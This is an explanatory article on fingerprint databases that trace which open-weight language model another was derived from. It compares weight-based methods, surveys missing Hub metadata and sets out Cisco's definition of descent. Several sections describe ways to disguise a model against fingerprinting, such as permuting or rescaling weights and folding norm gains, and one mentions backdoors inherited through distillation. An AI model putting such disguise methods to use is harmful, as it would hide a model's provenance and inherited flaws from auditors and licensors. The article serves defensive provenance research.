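# Fingerprint databases for tracing the ancestry and modification of open-weight AI models

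## What a checkpoint is, how it gets modified, and what counts as descent

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. People can then alter the model and publish the result under a new name. A fingerprint database stores compact signatures of known models. An investigator can use it to look up which earlier model an unidentified model was built from and, to some extent, how it was modified. This is useful when a security team needs to find out whether a model it runs inherits a known flaw, or when a developer suspects that a competitor has relabelled its work.

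Much of the publishing happens on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and demo apps. Its catalogue page, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey of the site.

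### The files in a model repository

Each model on the Hub has a folder of files called a repository. Together, the files make up a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model that includes its weights and whatever else a computer needs to run it.

The weight files hold the model's matrices and take up nearly all the space, roughly 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. The two common file formats are safetensors and GGUF. A safetensors file opens with a header that lists every matrix's name, number format, shape and position in the file (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). GGUF is the format of llama.cpp and Ollama, programs for running models on one's own machine, and it usually holds weights in compressed form.

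The other files are small. The configuration, config.json, gives the model's dimensions, such as the number and width of its layers. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens, because a language model works on numbers. The chat template is a script that arranges a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. FriendliAI (2025), a company that runs models for customers, advises publishers to ship it as chat_template.jinja and warns that chat may break without it. The publisher describes the model in the model card, README.md. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a block of metadata at the top of that file, with fields for language, licence, training datasets and base model.

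Some of these parts are much easier to replace than others. Anyone can rewrite the card or the template in a minute. The tokenizer is harder to swap because the weights depend on its numbering of the tokens. Replacing the weights means paying to train the model again, so investigators look at the weights first.

### Ways of changing a model

A derivative is a model that someone made by changing, compressing or combining the weights of earlier ones. The model the maker started from is its base model, or parent. If parent and child have matrices of the same shape, an investigator can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix, and obtain the weight delta:

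D = W(child) − W(parent)

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, often a fairly small set of examples of the behaviour the maker wants. Every weight may change, but most change only slightly, so D has few zeros and its entries are mostly small. Continued pretraining resumes the original next-token training on a much larger body of new text, such as legal documents or text in another language, and so produces larger entries in D. Makers who add a language sometimes also extend the tokenizer, which adds rows to the matrix that has one row per token.

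LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than the full model contains. The maker freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each matrix to be changed; their product is the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, D is then B × A, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 16, the update takes 131,072 numbers, under one per cent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Some publishers upload only the thin matrices, as an adapter that can't be used without the parent model. Others add the product to the weights and upload a complete model, whose files then carry no label showing that LoRA was used. D still has low rank in that case, apart from rounding. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, point out that two LoRA derivatives of one parent,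 with ranks r₁ and r₂, also differ from each other by a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂.

A merge combines the weights of several models without any further training. The simplest merge is a weighted average. A popular variant, task arithmetic, starts from a base B that the parents share and adds a portion of each parent's delta:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

A merged model has two or more parents, so a model family that includes merges forms a graph rather than a tree. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

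Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them. D is then the rounding error, which is small and spread over nearly every entry. Quantization saves a lot of space, and a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir examined takes up 4.4 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to put quantized versions in separate repositories, so a single release can account for several entries in the catalogue.

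Pruning removes weights that contribute little. The mildest form sets individual entries to zero, so D equals −W at those positions and zero everywhere else. A maker can also remove whole neurons or layers. The shapes then no longer match, so one must match the surviving rows to the original rows before subtracting.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike the other modifications, it copies behaviour but no weights, so the student can have any architecture. The teacher's influence does show in the text the student writes. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* takes each sentence written by the distilled student and compares the probabilities assigned to it by the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student. Some of the sentences trace back to the teacher, because the student would have been unlikely to produce them before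 distillation.

All of these operations except distillation leave a child whose weights stay recognisably near the parent's. Independently trained models don't have this similarity. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so two training runs from different random starts arrive at differently arranged numbers even if the finished models do the same job. To compare two matrices, each can be treated as one long list of numbers. The cosine between the lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If both lists have the same geometric length, the size of their difference relative to either one is √(2(1 − cosine)). For unrelated matrices this ratio is about 1.4, so the "delta" is larger than either matrix. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine between fine-tunes of a common base at 0.99 and above, and at 0.99 the ratio is about 0.14.

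### Why the origin gets lost

Publishers on the Hub can record a model's parentage in the card's metadata by filling in the base_model field with the parent's identifier, or with a list of parents for a merge. The relation, which either the site infers or the publisher states, can be adapter, merge, quantized or finetune, but there is no option for distillation.

Publishers can leave the field blank or omit the model card entirely, since model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. No one checks entries against the weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir call the field "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Some training software adds metadata automatically, and people fill in some of what is missing by hand. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, the Hugging Face employee nielsr offered one publisher the missing field,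 a licence entry and a link to the code. A colleague, davanstrien, made a similar offer for another model in *Add base model metadata* so that users could see its lineage. Hugging Face has also asked volunteers to help, but with three million models, manual repair can reach only a small part of the catalogue.

For their 2024 paper, Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 800,000 Hub models and found that about 470,000, close to 60 per cent, had no usable information on their origin. About 290,000 of these had no card at all. The researchers used a language model to read the other 510,000 cards, and some 35 per cent of them held nothing useful about an earlier model. Many of the remaining cards name only the root of the family and skip the direct parent. From 500 cards that they read themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of these remaining cards name the parent, which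 would be about a fifth of the whole collection.

The second count comes from the 2025 *Atlas* paper, written when the Hub held about 1.5 million models. Horwitz and colleagues report there that fewer than 30 per cent of models specify a parent. They also repeat the 60 per cent figure, but for models without any documentation. Later writers, including Bin Adil and Aamir, cite the *Atlas* for the claim that over 60 per cent of models document no parentage, although the paper's own count puts that share above 70 per cent. Some models that name no parent will have been trained from scratch, so neither figure is exactly the share of derivatives that hide their origin. Both counts predate the Hub's growth to three million models.

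Information, including licence terms, is also lost from one generation to the next. One trending entry in the October 2026 catalogue, with 1.73 million downloads, had a name made of fifteen hyphenated parts, starting with "Qwen3.8-27B", including "Cold-Fusion" and "Heretic", and ending in "GGUF". A reader can guess from this that the model descends from Qwen and was converted to GGUF, with an unknown number of steps in between, but the guess relies on a name the publisher chose. Cisco, a network-equipment maker that also builds AI security tools, points out that a publisher can also fake the documentation or deliberately remove the metadata.

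### Fingerprints, file hashes and watermarks

Since the paperwork is so unreliable, the evidence has to come from the model itself. Three techniques do this, and people sometimes confuse them.

A file hash is a short string computed from the bytes of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. Hashes are therefore ideal for recognising exact copies but nearly useless for tracing derivatives. One step of fine-tuning changes the hash, as does converting the weights from safetensors to GGUF, even when the numbers stay the same, so different hashes are no evidence that two models are unrelated.

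A watermark is a mark that the developer plants in a model before release. For example, the developer might train the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase, and later try that prompt on a suspect model. This can give the owner good evidence, but it doesn't help with the many models already in circulation without a watermark.

A fingerprint needs no such preparation, because an investigator computes it from the finished model. Fingerprint designers choose features that stay similar when someone modifies the model. Some researchers also use "fingerprint" for planted keys, as in "instructional fingerprinting", so Bin Adil and Aamir distinguish injected fingerprints from intrinsic ones. A database that covers other people's models has to rely on intrinsic fingerprints.

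The drawback is that comparing fingerprints gives a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and any threshold carries some risk of a false match, which is a report that one model descends from another when it does not. Judging whether a match is false requires a definition of "descends", and there is less agreement on that definition than one might expect.

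### What counts as descent

Cisco published a definition in April 2026, under the rather grand title of Model Provenance Constitution, to give its open-source fingerprinting tool a fixed standard to measure against. Two models share provenance, in Cisco's wording, "if, and only if, a causal chain of weight derivation connects them". Any one of five conditions creates the link:

- direct descent: the maker started training from an already trained checkpoint;
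- indirect descent: the maker distilled the model from a teacher;
- mechanical transformation: quantization, pruning, merging or conversion to another format;
- identity: a byte-for-byte copy;
- transitivity: any sequence of the above.

Descent is transitive, so a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tunes still descends from the original base, however faint the resemblance has become. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, distinguishes derivation, which either took place or did not, from measurable similarity, which is a matter of degree and may fade over several steps.

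Cisco also lists nine ways that models come to be related. Seven are described above: copying and reformatting, fine-tuning, continued pretraining, distillation, quantization and other compression, adapters such as LoRA, and merging. The other two are vocabulary-modified derivation, in which the maker changes the tokenizer but builds on the old weights, and structural modification with weight inheritance, in which the maker alters the architecture, for instance by removing layers, and keeps the weights in the parts that remain.

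Cisco then lists eight resemblances that do not count as descent. Four concern models that look related: an independent reproduction of a published design, two sizes of one family, two models that share a family name but were trained separately on different text (Google's T5 and the multilingual mT5), and separate training runs from one random seed. The other four are shared features: a similar architecture that two teams developed independently, matrices that happen to have the same dimensions, a common vocabulary, and a common training objective. Cisco draws the line this tightly because, if architecture counted, a licence claim could extend to every model with the same design, and auditors would face an unmanageable number of false alarms.

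OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama design trained from scratch, is an example of an excluded case. Its matrices have the same shapes as those of Llama 2, so the subtraction W(child) − W(parent) runs without an error, but the result is meaningless. Under Cisco's definition the two models are unrelated, and Cisco's tool also found no relation between them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Bin Adil and Aamir include OpenLLaMA in their reference database to test whether a method mistakes matching shapes for shared weights.

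Two sizes of one model family are likewise unrelated if the developer trained each from its own random start, as Meta did with the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2. But a model of a different size is a descendant if the developer changed the structure of an existing model and kept inherited weights. NVIDIA did this to produce the Nemotron models with 4 and 49 billion weights, which Chang and colleagues list as Llama-based, although Meta never released Llama 3.1 or 3.3 in those sizes. Tracing descent between models of different sizes therefore requires finding out whether the developer cut the smaller model from the larger one, distilled it, or trained it separately.

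A random seed fixes the random numbers used at the start of training. Two runs from the same seed can therefore start from identical weights, but those weights are untrained and neither run took anything from the other, so the resulting models are unrelated under Cisco's definition. Yet Bin Adil and Aamir cite SeedPrints, a method whose designers found that biases from the seed persist through training. A fingerprint that picks up those biases could correctly detect a similarity between the two models and still produce a false match under Cisco's definition.

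Training on another model's synthetic data is a difficult case for the definition. According to Chang and colleagues, formal distillation creates a link under the Constitution, but training on synthetic data alone "currently" does not. NVIDIA has documented its use of Qwen models to generate training data. Under this definition, a Nemotron model that NVIDIA built on its own weights has no Qwen ancestor, even if Qwen models generated some of its training data.

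Weight derivation does not seem to support this distinction, because no weights pass from teacher to student in distillation. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, as it does with synthetic data. One could separate students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token from those trained only on finished text, but common usage does not. For example, the documented parent of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from its own, much larger R1. Chang and colleagues classify the NVIDIA model under Qwen, and its weights support that. Whether R1 is also an ancestor depends on whether one calls DeepSeek's fine-tuning distillation, as the model's name does, or training on synthetic data, which is an equally accurate description.

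There is a reasonable case for including distillation anyway. Cisco wrote its definition for people who worry about inherited flaws, and Chang and colleagues point to research in which specially constructed backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) passed from teacher to student. A definition that left distillation out would treat such a student as clean. But the same worry applies to some synthetic data, so the argument supports a wider definition than the one Cisco adopted. Including distillation also commits Cisco to links that its own tool may be unable to detect. Bin Adil and Aamir regard distillation as invisible, by construction, to any analysis of weights. Cisco's tool made four errors when Cisco tested it on 111 pairs of models, one of them involving a 12-layer model distilled into four layers of half the width. Help Net Security reports that Cisco attributed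 these errors to fundamental limits of comparing weights pair by pair.

Others define descent differently. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues used a much narrower definition, in which a model's parent was the single model it was fine-tuned from, and they left merges largely to future work. Their *Atlas*, a year later, also counted merging and quantization as links, but still defined links as transformations of weights. Hugging Face's four relations are much the same. Developers of generative models may want a far broader definition. *Training Data Provenance Verification*, a paper on image generators, treats unauthorised training on a generator's synthetic images as misuse that the generator's owner should be able to detect, whatever weights the offender started from. A licensor can write its own definition into its terms. Governments that sort models by country often use the publisher's address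 and so do not consider descent.

Chang and colleagues use "model provenance" only for the causal history of the weights. They have separate headings for the organisations that developed and released the model, the sources of its training data, the models that generated or graded that data, the parties that can still update or control a running system, and the behaviour that a tester can observe. This leaves open whether distillation belongs with the weights or with the data, but it suggests that a database should record what kind of link exists between two models, so that a licensor and a security team can each apply their own definition to the same entry.

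## Fingerprints computed from the weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch fills each matrix with small random values, then adjusts them during long training on an enormous amount of text. A weight's final value depends partly on its starting value, so starting from a new set of random values leads to entirely different weights, while fine-tuning changes the finished weights only slightly. Weight fingerprints rely on this difference. They summarize the weights in different ways, so different alterations make them fail.

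Most fingerprints computed from the weights use the same few parts of a model. Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens and has four matrices: query, key, value and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). The feed-forward block processes each token separately and has two or three matrices. An embedding matrix before the stack holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

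### The cosine between flattened weights

The plainest comparison extends the cosine between two matrices to whole models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, flattened all the weight matrices and biases of a model into a single vector θ and compared two models by the cosine:

cos(θ_A, θ_B) = ⟨θ_A, θ_B⟩ / (‖θ_A‖ · ‖θ_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator divides out the two lengths, so multiplying a whole model by a constant does not change the result.

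If fine-tuning adds a delta that is 5 per cent as long as the parent and orthogonal to it, a parent of length 1 has a child of length √(1 + 0.05²), and the cosine between them is 1/√1.0025, or about 0.9988. For two unrelated models, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If their entries are independent and centred on zero, the cosine over n positions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Bin Adil and Aamir sample about 524,288 positions for each kind of matrix, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0014. The fine-tune's cosine is then some 700 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated models, so a small sample of the weights is enough to tell them apart.

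Real models behave much like this. Zeng and colleagues measured ten derivatives of Meta's first LLaMA-7B, including chat models, a LoRA fine-tune, a model with image input, and Chinese versions with extra pretraining. All ten scored between 0.9952 and 0.9991 against the parent, which corresponds to orthogonal deltas of roughly 4 to 10 per cent of the parent's length. Four independently trained models of the same size, including Meta's successor to LLaMA, Llama 2, scored between 0.003 and 0.015.

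Those background scores are tiny, but they are hundreds of times larger than the independence assumption predicts for almost seven billion weights. A likely reason is that transformers contain short scaling vectors whose entries start at 1 in every model and mostly stay positive. These vectors make up a larger share of a small model's weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 12-layer models from different random starts and measured cosines of 0.30 and 0.33 between unrelated ones. Tracing small models therefore requires background scores measured on small models.

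Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the resemblance by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on an instruction dataset with an added penalty on its cosine similarity to the parent. As the similarity fell, the model's benchmark scores quickly dropped to the level of guessing. They concluded that a model can hardly keep its parent's abilities without keeping a high cosine similarity. That holds for this kind of training, but rearranging the weights can lower the similarity while preserving the abilities, as described below.

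Extensive further training weakens the signal. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, scored 0.686 in Tong and colleagues' comparison. They counted this as a miss because they applied a cut-off of 0.8 to every similarity score. That cut-off seems harsh for a measure on which unrelated models of this size score about 0.01. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose the best cut-off for each method they compared, which was 0.12 for this one. Code Llama's score is well above that, as is the 0.505 that Llemma, a mathematics model, scored against Llama 2.

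Rounding the weights has little effect on the cosine. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its parent, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Pruning has a larger but predictable effect. If it only sets some weights to zero, the cosine equals the length of the pruned weight vector divided by the length of the original. Zeroing the smaller half, by magnitude, of a bell-shaped set of weights removes only 7 per cent of the squared length and gives a cosine of 0.96. Wang and colleagues measured 0.91 for a copy of Llama 2 with half its weights pruned and 0.78 for one with 70 per cent pruned, both after retraining.

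The method fails when the matrices no longer line up. Researchers made the two Sheared-LLaMA models by cutting Llama 2 down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Both scored 0.0000 against Llama 2 in Wang and colleagues' test, the same as the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rearranged weights

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a person can disguise a model without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues describe these ways to do so in a transformer:

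- Reorder the hidden units of a feed-forward block, by permuting the columns of its first matrix and the rows of its second in the same way.
- Multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C and W_K by the transposed inverse of C. Attention depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, in which C cancels. The same trick works for W_V and W_O.
- Reorder the dimensions of the embedding matrix, and every later matrix to match.

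Many recent models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, which restricts the choice of C for W_Q and W_K but still allows many options. The disguised model gives the same answers, but its cosine similarity to the original falls. Wang and colleagues measured 0.60 for a rescaled Llama 2 and 0.39 for a permuted one. Weights can also be rearranged for ordinary reasons. The program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF reorders rows of the query and key matrices, and Bin Adil and Aamir have to reverse this before they can compare a GGUF file with its parent.

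Zeng and colleagues' remedy is to compare products in which these changes cancel:

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ

M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward matrices, and X holds the embeddings of a fixed number of tokens. The researchers pick the rarest tokens in a large reference text, because later training is likely to change those embeddings least. They compute the products for the last two layers only and take the cosine between the two models' results. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses this measure as a baseline, adds that each row is standardised first.

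On these products, the ten LLaMA derivatives scored between 0.91 and 0.9995, with the two Chinese models lowest. In Tong and colleagues' test, Code Llama scored 0.34 against Llama 2, about half its plain cosine similarity. Each product combines several matrices that all changed during training, so the products seem less reliable than plain cosine similarity after heavy training, though they protect better against disguise.

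Zeng and colleagues intended their method for secret models as well as open ones. They use an image generator to turn the products into a picture of a dog, so that related models produce pictures of similar dogs. A company could publish the picture with a cryptographic proof that it computed the picture honestly, without revealing any weights.

### Curves of standard deviations

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, keep far less information. For each layer l and each of the four attention matrices M, they compute one number, the standard deviation of the entries:

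σ_l = std(M_l)

A model with 48 layers yields four curves of 48 points each. The researchers shift and rescale each curve to mean 0 and variance 1, then compute its correlation with the matching curve from the other model. If the models differ in depth, they use linear interpolation to stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one.

The curves of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct lie almost exactly on those of the Llama model it came from, and the curves of two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-7B match their parent's as closely. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design with several alternative feed-forward blocks per layer. This result mattered to Yoon and colleagues because they were accusing Huawei of a similar conversion, in a dispute covered later.

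The method's weakness is that unrelated models can also score high. Most correlations among twelve models from different families fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Short, smooth curves correlate easily, so a correlation of 0.8 is much weaker evidence than a weight cosine of 0.5. Yoon and colleagues caution that the method may not work below a billion weights, and results from Tong and colleagues' 12-layer models support this. After further training on computer code, a true descendant scored 0.489 and an unrelated model 0.445. After training on children's stories, the unrelated model scored 0.950. For large models, the curves can do better than the cosine. Code Llama, for example, scored 0.948 against Llama 2.

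Reordering the entries of a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues describe the method as robust to linear projection too, which is true of rotations but not of projections in general. Doubling the query matrix in layer 10 and halving the key matrix there doesn't affect the model's output, but it puts a kink at layer 10 in both matrices' curves of standard deviation by layer. Rescaling an entire curve doesn't remove the kink.

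Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a close relative of these curves that they call Trace. In place of the standard deviation they compute, for each layer,

t(W) = √tr(WᵀW)

which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then correlate the curves of two models and average over all the kinds of matrix. They wanted a score that separates three levels of relatedness: independent models, different sizes from one series, and models with a common base. In tests on more than 110 pairs, Trace separated independent models from same-series ones more clearly than the standard-deviation curves did.

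The two measures are nearly the same mathematically. If a matrix's entries average to zero, t(W) is their standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries, and this constant factor doesn't affect a correlation. Trace also covers the feed-forward matrices, which probably explains most of the improvement.

The improvement may hurt a search for parents. Cisco's definition treats two sizes of one series as unrelated if the developer trained them separately, so a measure that scores them above the background makes false matches more likely. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 model and one Qwen3 model averaged 0.479, between the averages for independent and same-series pairs. Trace seems better suited to guessing which developer's family an unknown model belongs to.

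### Norm and bias vectors

The scaling vectors mentioned above belong to normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers for each token and multiply each one by a learned gain. Some models also add learned offsets (biases). These vectors are short. A model of width 4,096 with 32 layers and two normalisations per layer, plus a final one, has 266,240 gains, or about half a megabyte. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore read the vectors in full and compare them by cosine, layer by layer. They list these vectors as surviving heavy training.

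The raw cosine between two models' gains is misleading because the gains are mostly positive. If the gains in two unrelated models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. Subtracting each model's average gain before computing the cosine removes this effect. Otherwise, the investigator has to compare the score with those of unrelated pairs of models.

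Yoon and colleagues avoid these vectors because they are easy to manipulate. For example, a person can multiply each row of the following matrices by the corresponding gain and then set all the gains to 1. The model still computes the same function, but the fingerprint is gone. Gains of exactly 1 would look odd in a trained model, so someone might notice the change. Norm and bias vectors work best for tracing models whose publishers aren't hiding anything, and those publishers account for most of the missing parents on the Hub.

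### Singular values

Any matrix W can be written as U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices, meaning rotations or reflections, and Σ is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, called the singular values. The singular values measure how much W stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.

Rotating a matrix changes the directions but not the strengths. If R and S are orthogonal, then

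R W S = (R U) Σ (Sᵀ V)ᵀ

R U and Sᵀ V are also orthogonal, so the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition with the same Σ. For example, a quarter turn changes the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (0, −1) and (3, 0). The cosine between the two matrices is 0, yet both have singular values 3 and 1. Reordering rows or columns is a special case of this rule.

Rescaling, unlike rotation, changes singular values. Wang and colleagues therefore start from products, as Zeng and colleagues do, and take the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O in each layer. The matrix C cancels inside each product. Reordering the embedding dimensions multiplies the product by an orthogonal matrix on each side, which does not change its singular values. When Wang and colleagues disguised a Llama 2 chat model by scaling and permutation, the similarity was 0.26 using singular values of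 the separate matrices and 0.976 using those of the products.

Their method, GhostSpec, relies on the largest singular values. Wang and colleagues cite Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, who found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. GhostSpec keeps the values that carry appreciable weight, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between each layer of one model and each layer of the other. An alignment algorithm then matches the layers in order, minimizing the total difference plus a small penalty for each skipped layer. A final formula converts the average difference across this alignment into a score with a maximum of 0.976, which indicates practically identical spectra.

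Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs built around Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false matches. The similarity scores were 0.953 for Llemma and 0.965 for the copy of Llama 2 with 70 per cent of its weights pruned. The two Sheared-LLaMA models, which the plain cosine had missed entirely, scored 0.89 and 0.90, slightly above the 0.85 cut-off. Unrelated models mostly scored near zero, but OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, scored 0.50 against Llama 2.

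The researchers had picked the cut-off to maximise F1 on those same pairs, which inflates the result. They then applied it unchanged to twelve new pairs from the 3-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 families and classified all of them correctly. A second version of the score, which correlates the layer averages, only just classified the unrelated MiniMA-3B correctly, with a score of 0.6097 against a cut-off of 0.61.

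Matching layers in order helps a great deal when models differ in depth. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with five derivatives and two unrelated models that all had different numbers of layers. On the correlation score, the average gap between related and unrelated models was 0.66 with their alignment and 0.46 when they instead kept evenly spaced layers from the deeper model. This suggests that Yoon and colleagues' interpolation, which also assumes even spacing, loses accuracy when someone removes a block of neighbouring layers.

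Computing the fingerprint of a model with 8 billion weights took 132 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and comparing two fingerprints took under a second. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights to move its singular values away from the original's. They report that it was hard to change the values much without harming the model, but a test on one small model is weak evidence of what a determined evader could do. *SELF* (2025) takes a similar approach but also uses eigenvalues, which stay the same when a product M becomes P⁻¹ M P.

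### Subspace alignment

Singular values are almost identical in a parent and an ordinary fine-tune, so they can't show how far the fine-tune has moved. Chen and colleagues use the directions in U for this purpose. From each matrix they keep the 256 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. For models A and B they then compute

C = U_Aᵀ U_B

The singular values of C are the cosines of the principal angles between the two 256-dimensional subspaces. They all equal 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. The researchers average the three smallest cosines in each matrix, then average the results over the three lowest-scoring layers and then over the different kinds of matrix, so the score reflects the parts that have rotated most.

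When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on growing portions of one instruction dataset, its alignment with the parent fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it, while the other weight measures stayed at 0.998 or above. Alignment was lower for official chat versions, at 0.814 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.632 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and only 0.184 for the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-4B. The training method also affects which matrices rotate most, in some cases the query matrices and in others the feed-forward ones.

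A score of 0.184 comes from the least aligned directions in the least aligned layers, so it doesn't show that most of the model has changed. The cut-off at 256 may also exaggerate the drop. Where the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their directions and push one of the smallest cosines towards zero. An unrelated model would presumably score low as well, so subspace alignment can be interpreted only after another signal has established that the models share a base. It also requires matrices of the same shape.

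### The signals in Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's fingerprinting tool, the Model Provenance Kit, combines five weight signals. Cisco's dataset card on Hugging Face describes them briefly, without formulas:

- EAS is a table of similarities among the embeddings of selected anchor tokens. Cisco calls the selection "script-aware", which suggests that the anchors cover several writing systems.
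- END is a histogram of the lengths of the embedding rows.
- NLF is a vector drawn from the normalisation layers.
- LEP is a profile of "energy" by layer. In this context the word usually refers to the sum of squared entries, which would make LEP a relative of Trace and the standard-deviation curves.
- WVC is a set of correlation-style summaries, one vector per layer.

EAS builds a table of how similar each model's tokens are to one another, then compares the two models' tables. Rotating the embedding space preserves the angles between tokens, so the table doesn't change. The table's size also doesn't depend on the model's width, so EAS can in principle compare models whose embedding matrices have different widths. But EAS and END both depend on the embedding matrix, so a maker who replaces the tokenizer and retrains the embeddings could defeat both. NLF presumably shares the weakness of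 other norm vectors, which is a reason to combine it with signals from elsewhere in the model.

Cisco's published fingerprints also include a sixth signal, WSP, which the card names but doesn't explain. The card warns users not to treat similarity scores as legal proof of lineage.

### Traces of the random seed

SeedPrints looks for traces of a model's random initial weights that survive training. Tong and colleagues fed 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained model. Its outputs were consistently biased towards some next tokens, and changing the random seed changed which tokens these were. The correlation between a trained model's biases and those of its untrained version was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance.

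The test needs the weights, but it runs the models instead of reading the numbers directly. It goes as follows:

1. Feed the same random input vectors to both models and record the outputs, either the scores for each token or the final hidden values.
2. In each model, find the output positions with the lowest average, and keep those that both models share.
3. For each shared position, compute the rank correlation between the two models across all the inputs.
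4. Compare these correlations with those from pure noise, and report a p-value. Below 0.01, the models count as relatives.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which develops the idea further, uses the positions with the highest preference instead.

Tong and colleagues trained models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting point, with p-values between 0.007 and less than 0.000000001 depending on the seed and the version of the test, and none matched another seed's starting point. They then trained one model further on computer code. The standard-deviation curves and both of Zeng and colleagues' cosines failed to recognise the resulting model at the 0.8 cut-off, but SeedPrints recognised it easily. SeedPrints also rejected an unrelated model with the same additional training.

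SeedPrints has a smaller advantage on finished models. Tong and colleagues used LeafBench, a benchmark of 58 models that covers six kinds of modification, to measure AUC, the chance that a true derivative scores higher than an unrelated model. SeedPrints reached 0.992, compared with 0.995 for the standard-deviation curves and 0.994 for Zeng and colleagues' products. On the benchmark's distilled models, the curves and the products both reached 1.000. That would be very surprising if the distilled models had inherited no weights, so they probably started from the source model's weights.

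Heavy training weakens the seed signal as well. Among derivatives of Llama 2, the p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for the chat model Vicuna, 0.0005 for a medical model trained on 48 billion more tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama. All three pass at the 0.01 level when a suspect is tested against a single candidate. But an investigator who checks a suspect against 100 unrelated models at that level should expect about one false match. The usual correction lowers the limit to 0.0001, which the medical model and Code Llama would fail.

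A match also shows only that two models share a starting point, which isn't descent under Cisco's definition. Tong and colleagues accurately describe the biases as a fingerprint present before training begins, but most people who search a fingerprint database want to know what happened after that.

### How the signals compare

The table gives results for individual models where the researchers published them. The AUC figures come from LeafBench and describe a whole group of models, so they aren't comparable with the similarity scores.

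| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Pruning | Change of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | Weights of matching shape | Very low; a sample is enough | 0.995 or more for ordinary tuning; 0.69 for Code Llama | 0.998 for a 4-bit copy | 0.78 with 70% of weights removed; fails if widths change | Unreliable |
| Zeng and colleagues' products | Weights and tokenizer | Low; two layers | 0.91 or more for ordinary tuning; 0.34 for Code Llama | AUC 1.000 | No published result here | Possible if the last layers remain |
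| Standard-deviation curves | Weights | Very low; one number per matrix | 0.95 for Code Llama; poor for very small models | AUC 1.000 | No published result here | Yes, by interpolation |
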